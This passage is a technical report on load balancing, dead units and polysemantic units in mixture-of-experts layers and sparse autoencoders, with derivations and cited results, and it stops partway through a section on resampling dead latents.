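# Load balancing, dead units and overcrowded features in mixture-of-experts models and sparse autoencoders

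## Experts, dictionary latents and how often each is used

A mixture-of-experts layer is a part of a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Engineers use these layers to make language models larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that researchers use to find out what a trained model represents. They train it to rewrite the model's internal state as a short list of active entries from a large dictionary.

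Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have different purposes, but both use only a few units out of many for each input. A *unit* here is an expert in a mixture-of-experts layer or a dictionary entry, called a *latent*, in an SAE. In both systems, some units go unused through most of training while others are active on nearly every input, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Most remedies for these problems even out how often units are used. Whether this makes the units easier to interpret or distorts what they represent depends on the details of both systems.

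### The mixture-of-experts layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token internally as a vector of numbers, its activations. In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer sends this vector through one feed-forward network, and every token uses all of that network's weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has $n$ feed-forward networks $E_1, \dots, E_n$ side by side. A small map, the router, turns the token's vector $x$ into one score $s_i(x)$ per expert, usually by multiplying $x$ by a learned matrix. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores, converts them into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), runs those $k$ experts and adds up their outputs:

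$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i(x))}{\sum_{j \in S(x)} \exp(s_j(x))}$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of $k$ selected experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used essentially this layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, with random noise added to the scores, and built versions with thousands of experts. Since the experts outside $S(x)$ don't run for that token, the parameter count can grow with $n$ while the experts' computation per token grows only with $k$. Among the models that Li (2026) surveys in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, GPT-OSS-120B selects 4 of 128 experts for each token, Qwen3-235B-A22B selects 8 of 128, and Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384. Some designs also include shared experts that run on every token. The counts below exclude shared experts because they bypass the router.

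### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time often fails because a neuron, a single entry of an activation vector, can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called *polysemantic*. This report also uses *overcrowded* for any unit that carries several unrelated concepts. A *monosemantic* unit responds to only one concept.

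One widely held explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

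Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, features in nearby directions look slightly active too. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference falls as features get sparser. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features with little overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions contains only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. If every feature has to activate at least one neuron, some neurons must then respond to more than one feature.

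An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. The idea descends from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the network maps an activation vector $x$ of length $d$ to $n > d$ latents, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

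$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each latent owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder direction, which governs when it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which it writes into the reconstruction whenever it fires. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while something keeps $z$ sparse. Four rules for this are common:

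- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss, which discourages activity but also shrinks the values that stay active.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets the number of active latents directly.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
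- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes every value below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents itself. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes it as $z \odot H(z - \theta)$, where $H$ is a step function and $\theta$ the threshold.

Superposition gives a reason to hope that each latent will represent a single feature. If a model stores sparse features as directions, a large enough dictionary can give each feature its own latent, and a latent shared between two unrelated features would have to write a compromise direction that fits both poorly. In one encouraging case, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly.

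The corresponding hope for experts is that one will handle medical text, say, and another mathematics. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to take many of them. In the two models they examined, the categories that shared an expert mostly did not resemble each other, though the groupings were somewhat more coherent than chance.

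### Usage frequency

The *usage frequency* of a unit is the fraction of tokens on which the layer selects it or, for a latent, on which it is non-zero. Over $T$ tokens,

$$f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{unit } i \text{ is active on token } t].$$

The fraction of tokens that activate a unit is called load for an expert and density for a latent. When each token activates exactly $k$ of $n$ units, these fractions sum to $k$, so their average is $k/n$ no matter what the router or encoder has learned. That average is 6.25% for Qwen3-235B-A22B and about 2.1% for Kimi K2. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses the example of a TopK SAE with 64 of 8,192 latents active, for which the average is about 0.8%. If the number of active latents varies from token to token, the average density is the mean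 number active divided by $n$.

Training can change how use is distributed among units but not the total. If 70% of the units in a layer are dead, the remaining 30% must be active, on average, 3.3 times as often as they would be if every unit were alive. Gao and colleagues trained some small SAEs on the model GPT-2 with 512 of 2,048 latents active at once, so the mean density was 25%. Researchers usually start to call a latent dense at 10%, so it was reasonable to expect dense latents in these SAEs, and many latents did fire very densely.

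In practice, the frequencies vary widely around the average. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) ranked the latents of publicly released SAEs by density and found that the curve closely follows a Zipf law ($R^2 = 0.982$), in which frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. The fit is worse beyond about rank 20,000, where Ayonrinde considers the latents underused. Word frequencies in natural language follow a similar curve, so a skewed distribution does not by itself indicate a problem.

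A unit is *alive* if its frequency over a stated window of data is not zero or near zero, and a set of units is *evenly used* if their frequencies are similar. Whether a unit counts as alive can depend on the length of the window. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, so a working latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead.

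Counts alone are not enough to tell whether units are specialised or interpretable. Units are *specialised* to the degree that knowing the kind of input helps predict which units are active, and a unit is *interpretable* if a person can correctly describe what it responds to. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens have the same $f_i$, even if one fires on legal citations and the other on an arbitrary scatter of tokens. Li similarly notes that low variation in load across experts helps the hardware but does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation.

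### How selection reinforces itself

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If expert $i$ is not among the $k$ selected on a token, the output $y$ does not depend on that expert's weights, so the token gives them no gradient. Similarly, an SAE latent at zero contributes nothing to $\hat{x}$, so the reconstruction error is unaffected by a small change to its decoder direction, or to its encoder direction as long as the latent stays off. Latents that never fire are therefore stuck, as Simon and colleagues put it.

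A small early lead can therefore grow. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router settle into giving large weights to the same few experts. The favoured experts trained faster, and the router then selected them even more. Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Input Domain Aware MoE*, work out where this comes from. Let $e_i$ be the router's vector for expert $i$, so that the expert's score on token $t$ is the dot product of $e_i$ with the token's vector $x_t$. The gradient of the task loss is

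$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_{t,i}\; p_{t,i}\,(\mu_{t,i} - \bar{\mu}_t)\; x_t.$$

The term $\mu_{t,i}$ measures how the loss would change if the layer output slightly more of what expert $i$ produces, and $\bar{\mu}_t$ is the weighted average of this quantity over the selected experts. Gradient descent moves $e_i$ towards tokens on which expert $i$ lowers the loss more than the selected experts do on average. The routing weight $p_{t,i}$ multiplies the step, so $e_i$ moves further when the weight is high. The factor $\delta_{t,i}$ is 1 if expert $i$ is selected and 0 otherwise, so unselected experts get no update from this term.

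That last zero is exact when the softmax runs over only the $k$ selected scores. Hua and colleagues define their softmax over all $n$ scores, so the denominator still passes some gradient to the scores of unselected experts, which their formula omits. In both versions, the unselected experts' own weights get no gradient from the task loss, so the feedback loop remains.

Ayonrinde explicitly compares SAEs with mixture-of-experts models. In a TopK SAE each token takes its $k$ best-matching latents, just as each token takes its $k$ best-scoring experts in ordinary routing, so a batch of $B$ tokens has $kB$ matches to share among all the latents. Ayonrinde suggests that latents with few matches get few updates, stay less useful and get even fewer matches, until they die. This is a plausible explanation for the low end of the density curve, but it cannot be the only one, because Simon and colleagues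 show that in some models most latents are dead at initialisation, before any gradient has reached them.

### Where the two systems differ

In a large model the experts sit on different processors, and the layer cannot finish until its busiest expert has. Uneven load therefore slows the layer, and Shazeer and colleagues add that it can also cause memory problems. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give this inefficiency as one of two reasons to balance experts. The other is that rarely used experts stay under-trained, which wastes their parameters.

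An SAE has only the second problem, lost capacity. Its latents are all rows and columns of the same two matrices, so a popular latent doesn't hold up a processor. Simon and colleagues note that with 70% of latents dead, a dictionary of 32,000 entries can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and the live latents may each have to cover more than one. Gao and colleagues report substantially worse reconstruction when many latents die. Neither finding is a reason to make the *live* latents fire equally often. An engineer may accept less specialised experts in exchange for faster training, but evening out latents has to be justified by the quality of the dictionary.

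A latent can also only write its decoder direction at some strength, whereas an expert is a whole network that can apply quite different transformations to different inputs. Even a clear description of when an expert runs therefore doesn't establish what it does. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, observe that each selected expert in a standard layer returns a full-width vector and that the layer adds these vectors together, so two experts with different specialities may change the same part of the representation.

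Experts are parts of the model, so changing how the router uses them changes what the model computes. Researchers fit an SAE to a trained model, and its latents describe that model without changing it. Mankash and colleagues stress that such a dictionary can be useful without being a unique or complete account of the model. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description, although they take the similar latents found in two separately trained models as some evidence for the former. Balancing an SAE's latents therefore risks a description that fits the model less well, while balancing experts changes the model itself and could make it worse.

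### A floor, a ceiling or equality

*Balancing* can mean any constraint on usage frequency, and people use the word for at least three. A floor requires that no unit go unused. A ceiling requires that no unit be active too often. Equality requires every unit to have the same frequency, which can only be $k/n$. A floor or ceiling set at exactly $k/n$ amounts to equality, because the average frequency is always $k/n$. Looser floors and ceilings permit unequal use, and meeting one does not ensure meeting the other. In the SAE with 64 of 8,192 latents active, a ceiling of 10% guarantees only that at least 640 latents are in use, and the other 7,552 could all be dead. A modest floor would still allow a latent to fire on every token, since the average over the rest would barely drop.

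SAE training usually aims to keep each latent above a minimum level of use, so researchers reset dead latents or train them with an extra loss. The concern is that a revived latent may only fit leftover error instead of representing a real feature of the model. Ayonrinde suspects that many revived latents remain poorly used.

Both kinds of model can limit how heavily a unit is used. In expert layers, a capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert may process in a batch, and some systems drop the tokens that exceed it. In SAEs, the limit is a penalty on dense latents, which activate on a large share of tokens. A dense latent may be a failure of training, or it may accurately represent something present in most text. In the second case, the penalty will break up a latent that was already correct.

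Requiring all units to be used equally often is the strongest demand, and it assumes that the things worth representing can be divided into $n$ equally common parts. Ayonrinde considered this for SAEs in which each latent takes a fixed quota of tokens. Equal quotas would make each firing as informative as possible if all features carried about the same information. But latents in existing SAEs are not equally common, so Ayonrinde instead set quotas that follow a Zipf curve, which still keep every latent alive.

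The standard target for experts is equal use, usually encouraged by an extra loss term that penalises uneven load. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) write in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* that routers without any balancing often converge on a few experts. But pushing towards uniform use may send similar tokens to different experts at different points in training, so that the experts end up learning redundant knowledge. The effect of balancing also depends heavily on the stretch of data over which use has to be equal. Qiu and colleagues found that common training software applies the constraint to only a handful of sequences at a time. If those sequences are all computer code, the constraint pushes the router to spread code evenly over every expert, and no expert can specialise in it. If use has to be equal only over a large and varied batch, an expert can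 handle mostly code, provided that its total load matches that of the other experts.

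## Dead units and why they die

No finite sample can show that a unit will never be active, so a count of dead units always depends on the window of data behind it. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $T$ tokens is then

$$(1-f)^T \approx e^{-fT}.$$

A latent that fires once per million tokens has a 77% chance of staying silent over 256,000 tokens and almost no chance of staying silent over 10 million. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million silent tokens, while Simon and colleagues use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples for their final counts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million inputs.

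### Latents that are almost dead

The choice matters little if silent latents stay silent as more examples are checked. In the SAEs that Simon and colleagues checked, the number of dead latents levelled off by about 100,000 examples, whether the model handled language, images or proteins. The choice matters more for latents that fire very rarely, and two sets of experiments found many of these.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that they could compare each latent with the true features. They counted dead latents over a million samples. Some kinds of SAE had more dead latents when few latents could be active at once, and many of these did fire, but too rarely for the window to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes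 cannot improve although much better ones exist. The benchmark's design supports this reading, because its rarest feature has a base rate of about 1 in 2,000 samples, and a latent that fires less than once in a million cannot be a good detector for any feature that common. A longer window would have counted these latents as alive, but they would have been no more useful.

Matching pursuit SAEs are an opposite case in the same benchmark. They choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit whatever the previous ones left over. They had no dead latents in any setting, but their latents matched the known features poorly, so keeping every latent alive does not guarantee a correct dictionary.

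In the other experiment, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model and found no truly dead latents. But about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, and these formed an ultra-low-frequency cluster clearly separate from the rest. They did not seem interpretable, and they contributed little. Removing them lowered the share of the layer's effect on the model's predictions that the SAE preserved from 92% to 91%. Nanda reports that in one of the original SAEs, 4% of the latents were dead and 7% were in the ultra-low-frequency cluster.

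Nearly all of the rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. Of the latents in the cluster, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's mean direction (1 means parallel), and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions were scattered. A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, learned almost the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two means. When Nanda forced the encoder to avoid this direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

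A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents are still dying. If a latent does nothing useful, the L1 penalty pushes it to fire less. The best way to fire less is to point the encoder so that almost all of the data lies on its negative side, and this alone could make many useless latents converge on the same direction. The process slows as a latent fires less, because its weights only change on tokens where it fires. Nanda found this persuasive, and it explains why blocking one shared direction produced another.

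It also predicts that the latents should keep getting rarer, which doesn't fit Nanda's training log well. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents drifted upwards in frequency, from below 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Nanda had been regularly resetting every latent below 1 in 100,000, which complicates the comparison. In a later attempt on a two-layer model, Nanda got truly dead latents and rather few ultra-rare ones. So it is still unclear what the cluster is or how common it is. A count of latents with zero firings can miss most of the wasted dictionary, so a histogram of firing frequencies is much more informative.

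Experts need a looser definition of dead, because a batch contains so many tokens that even a rarely used expert tends to receive a few. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) counts an expert as dead if its load, averaged over 2,000 training steps, is below 1% of an equal share. In the paper's model with 64 experts per layer, an equal share is 4,096 tokens per step, so the cutoff is about 41 tokens. In one run without balancing, 16.3% of experts were dead, although 94.3% received at least one token on an average step. At least a tenth of the experts were therefore dead but still receiving tokens, and a rule of zero use would have missed most of the dead experts.

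### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The rate also varied within ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the training setup was the same, the differences had to come from the activations.

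In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation vector have large values that barely change from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new SAE has random encoder directions and zero biases. If a latent's encoder has a weight of $+0.01$ on the large dimension, that dimension adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation (the value before ReLU or TopK) on every token. This outweighs the combined contribution of the other dimensions, so the latent always passes ReLU. A weight of $-0.01$ makes the pre-activation negative on every token, so the latent never passes ReLU.

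The general version needs only the mean activation $\mu$. Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$, a random vector of length 1. Its pre-activation on a token with activation $x$ splits into two parts:

$$z_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the content of the text. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define

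$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual dimensions. A high $\gamma$ means that the shift dominates.

It takes only a few steps to get from $\gamma$ to a death rate. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is approximately Gaussian. Across latents, the shift therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signal has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal is large enough to overcome the shift on at least one of $N$ tokens. Simon and colleagues put the cutoff at the point where they expect exactly one such token:

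$$N\,[1-\Phi(C)] = 1, \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and $C$ is the number of standard deviations that the largest of $N$ signals typically reaches. For $N = 100{,}000$ it is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this cutoff by the standard deviation of the shift cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and gives

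$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dead rate is around 1 in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$, so most dictionaries would have no dead latents. It rises to $\Phi(-0.85)$, or about 20%, at $\gamma = 5$ and to $\Phi(-0.28)$, or about 39%, at $\gamma = 15$. As $\gamma$ grows, the rate approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because a random direction is equally likely to have a positive or a negative shift, and latents with a positive shift always pass ReLU.

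Lengthening the window from 10,000 tokens to a million raises $C$ in the formula from 3.72 to 4.75, which at $\gamma = 5$ lowers the predicted rate of this kind of death only from about 23% to 17%.

TopK makes survival harder, since a positive pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest of $n$. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ between latents by much more than the signal can change, so nearly the same latents win on every token. The bar is then roughly constant. It is the value that only a fraction $k/n$ of shifts exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Putting this bar in place of zero in the derivation gives

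$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the predicted share of dead latents is about 94% at $\gamma = 5$ and 98% at $\gamma = 15$. These figures count every latent that never reaches the top $k$, including those that ReLU already sets to zero. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches $1-k/n$, here 99.2%, where the same 64 latents fire on every input and the rest never fire. An outlier-heavy layer therefore produces both dead latents and always-on latents for the same reason.

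### How well the formula predicts death

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The death rate always rose with $\gamma$. It followed the same curve whether they changed the mean or the spread, which is good evidence that it depends on the ratio of the two. They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Without fitting anything to the data, they found a Spearman correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. This measure compares only rank order, and a perfect match would give 1.

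The AlphaFold3 activations and one layer of ESM3 both have $\gamma \approx 15$, and in both cases about 98% of latents were dead at the start, as the TopK formula predicts. By contrast, the representative GPT-2 layer has $\gamma$ below 1.

A few very long activation vectors can inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small, even though a vector's length does not affect the TopK ranking on its token. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before they compute $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, is negative, at $-0.61$.

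Real signals are also not always Gaussian. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal in 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with about 4.3 for a Gaussian. Occasional extreme tokens keep alive some latents that the formula counts as dead. In the layers of ESM3 and a related protein model where this effect was most visible, the formula's estimate of death by ReLU was 5 to 15% too high. For layers with such heavy tails, the formula is best treated as an upper bound.

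Training revives some of the latents that are dead before the first step, though very slowly when $\gamma$ is high. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand avoids this kind of death altogether.

### Too few directions, or too much pressure

Removing the mean doesn't help with every model. In Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of latents were still dead at initialisation after Simon and colleagues removed the mean, and about 58% were dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions but are low-rank, with 99% of their variance along just 4 directions.

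In the extreme case where centred activations varied along a single line, each latent's pre-activation would be a fixed number $a_i$ times the token's position on the line. TopK would always select the $k$ latents with the largest $a_i$ on one side of zero and the $k$ with the most negative $a_i$ on the other. At most $2k$ latents could fire, which is 128 of 8,192 in the usual configuration, so 98.4% would be dead even with no mean offset.

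Evo1 has a few more directions than that, but the competition among its latents is still very uneven. The live latents had 2.9 times the median pre-activation variance of the dead ones. Some low-variance latents survived because they peaked on tokens where the usual winners were weak. Others with moderate variance died because they rose and fell in step with a stronger latent and so never outranked it. To check the cause, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across directions, and the death rate fell steadily from 73% to zero. The problem was milder in the earliest layers of four other models, where 20 to 25% of latents were dead after centring.

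Latents can also be healthy at the start and die during training, often because of the pressure to be sparse. Take a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and a feature that is present with strength $a$. With an L1 penalty, training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises

$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z,$$

and the solution is $z = a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Any feature whose strength never exceeds $\lambda/2$ is not worth the penalty, so a latent devoted to it goes silent. Simon and colleagues saw this in a ReLU SAE trained on centred activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at initialisation for geometric reasons, but with the strongest penalty they tried, around 80% died during training. Nanda's first few SAEs failed in the same way, with almost every latent dead, because the penalty was too high.

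TopK has no such penalty, but a small $k$ can have a similar effect because fewer latents can be active on each input. In the weather-model study, SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when the dictionary was large, and some never did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found more near-dead latents in their sparsest SAEs.

Large learning rates can kill latents too, since one oversized step may push a latent's pre-activations below zero on all the data. Simon and colleagues also describe a subtler problem with Adam, the usual training algorithm, which sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients. Those averages go stale while a latent is inactive, so if the latent then fires briefly, it can receive a disproportionately large update that makes it inactive again.

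What we can infer from a dead latent depends on why it died. When the mean offset is the cause, the random draw of encoder directions determines which latents die, so their deaths are not evidence about which concepts the model represents, and reviving them is unlikely to override something the SAE had learned. A latent that died under the L1 penalty is harder to interpret, because it may have been fitting a real feature that reduced reconstruction error too little to offset the penalty. The SAE may also have more latents than the data can support. We can't tell these cases apart from the number of dead latents alone.

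### How experts starve

*Robust Experts* (2025) explains that experts also start out unequal, because random weights and random batches give them different scores before the first training step. If the router gives an expert too little probability on every input, that expert may never receive any gradient. A linear router's scores split into a shift and a signal, as an SAE's pre-activations do, so a large activation mean should favour the same experts on every token, at least at initialisation. This is an inference from the algebra, because Simon and colleagues tested only SAEs.

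What happens next depends on the feedback loop between selection and learning. In a simple model of this loop in *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026), an arbitrarily small early advantage can grow until one expert takes everything. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, adds a force in the other direction. Two experts each have a score. The score of the selected expert rises by an amount proportional to $a$, and both scores decay towards zero at a rate $\rho$. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the scores into probabilities of selection, and a lower temperature makes the choice more decisive. On average, the difference $y$ between the two scores follows

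$$\dot{y}=a\tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{2\tau}\right)-\rho y.$$

The hyperbolic tangent here is also the difference between the two experts' shares of the tokens. For small $y$ it is roughly $y/2\tau$, so a small lead grows if $a/2\tau > \rho$, or equivalently $a > 2\rho\tau$. Below this threshold the router returns to an even split after any disturbance, while above it the even split is unstable and the router ends up favouring one expert. At twice the threshold, the stable solutions give one expert about 98% of the tokens and the other about 2%. A modest push towards the less-used expert does not undo this, because each lopsided state is stable until the push passes a second threshold.

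The model leaves out almost everything about a real mixture-of-experts layer, including what the experts learn. But it shows that self-reinforcing selection alone can produce collapse, and that collapse can be abrupt as conditions change, so a router that looks stable under one setting may fail under a slightly different one.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ask why a starved expert stays starved even when using it more would lower the loss. Suppose two experts are blended by softmax weights, and the neglected one has weight $x$. Let $A$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if weight moved to it from the other expert. When gradient descent adjusts the router's scores, their equations reduce to

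$$\dot{x}=2A\,x^2(1-x)^2.$$

One factor of $x$ appears because the loss is barely sensitive to the score of an expert with a tiny weight, and the other because a change in that score barely changes the weight. If $A$ stays roughly constant, the time to recover from a small weight $\varepsilon$ is about $1/(2A\varepsilon)$. An expert that has fallen to a weight of 0.1% therefore takes ten times as long to recover as one at 1%, even though it is just as useful. Recovery is harder still under top-$k$ selection, because only the selected experts contribute to each output.

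Xu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified setting with trainable experts, the router eventually gives every expert some weight again. So starvation is temporary in theory, but can easily last longer than a training run.

### Dead experts without balancing

Most large models use some form of balancing, so there are few direct measurements of what happens without it. Hou and Yurtsever provide some from models with 16 expert layers and 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer, with an eighth of the experts selected for each token. All the models had the same total number of parameters, so those with more experts had smaller ones. Halfway through training, the data switched abruptly to computer code. The table gives the percentage of experts that were dead over the final 2,000 steps, followed by the percentage with less than a quarter of an equal share, including the dead ones.

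| Experts per layer | Books, then code | Six non-code sources, then code | Seven sources including code, then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.4% / 38.7% | 5.1% / 41.4% | 5.9% / 37.9% |
| 32 | 12.3% / 44.3% | 10.0% / 51.8% | 9.2% / 42.6% |
| 64 | 16.3% / 45.4% | 19.9% / 48.6% | 23.5% / 56.1% |

In the books-to-code runs, this comes to roughly 1, 4 and 10 dead experts per layer. The dead share rose with the number of experts in all three settings. That trend is more convincing than any one figure, since each figure comes from a single random seed. Most experts stayed in use, but close to half received very few tokens, while in the 64-expert books-to-code run the busiest expert in a layer helped process about 89% of tokens. The dead experts were mostly in the deeper half of the network.

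The final window contains only code, so an expert that had specialised entirely in prose would also count as dead. The numbers don't distinguish such an expert from one that never learned anything. Whether an expert counts as dead therefore depends on the kind of data in the window as well as its length.

Many experts seem to die early in training. The released model OLMoE was first trained with a balancing loss. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training it on code with balancing switched off, only about 1% of its experts died, though 29% fell below a quarter of an equal share. Training for five times as long hardly changed either figure. However, the learning rate was much lower than in the runs from scratch, which may partly explain why fewer experts died.

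### What dead units cost

The most direct effect of dead latents is lost capacity. Simon and colleagues measured this in ESM3 by counting how many of 187 known biological concepts were reliably detected by at least one latent. An ordinary SAE with 2,048 latents captured 61 concepts. One with 8,192 latents captured 73, but only around 1,400 of its latents were alive. With the mean removed from the activations, the smaller dictionary captured 100 and the larger one 127. The large dictionary with many dead latents therefore captured fewer concepts than a dictionary a quarter of its size with few dead latents.

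This also makes a missing latent hard to interpret. If no latent responds to a concept, the model may not represent that concept, or the concept may be one of many that the autoencoder had too few live latents to cover.

The survivors may also become more overcrowded, but this is less certain. On artificial data with 100 known features and a very high $\gamma$ of 40, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.38, compared with 0.97 once the mean was removed. In ESM3, Simon and colleagues scored each latent by how closely related its strongest inputs were. Removing the mean doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5, but the number with any score at all rose from about 1,400 to about 5,000, so the *proportion* of high scorers among scored latents fell. Removing the mean therefore produced more good latents in total, but the scores don't show that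 the average survivor was more overcrowded when the mean was left in.

How much dead experts harm a model depends on how well the remaining experts can fit the data. Kiselev trained a tiny model with two experts, each able to draw only one straight line, on data that needed two. When the router collapsed onto a single expert, the error rose because one line had to fit both parts of the data. Large experts are far more flexible. In Hou and Yurtsever's 64-expert books-to-code runs, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.30 without balancing, even though a sixth of the experts were dead, and between 3.29 and 3.31 with balancing. The loss therefore gave almost no sign of the dead experts. A researcher trying to interpret which experts are active would still have fewer to distinguish between, and the busiest expert would reveal very little about the input because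 it was active on nearly nine tokens in ten.

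## Reviving dead latents

The reconstruction loss gives a dead latent no gradient, so the latent can recover only if something else changes. Early remedies either overwrite its weights or add a second loss that gives it a gradient. Both push the latent toward reconstructing what the live latents miss, but this error may not correspond to any concept. Later remedies adjust the biases or the activations before training so that fewer latents start out dead.

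### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new weights that pointed towards badly reconstructed inputs. A large error on an input suggests that the dictionary is missing something that the input contains. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give the full procedure for a more recent version. At regular intervals, the training program lists the latents that have not fired since the last check. For each one it draws an input $x$ from the dataset, subtracts the SAE's reconstruction and scales the remaining error to length 1:

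$$u = \frac{x-\hat{x}}{\|x-\hat{x}\|}.$$

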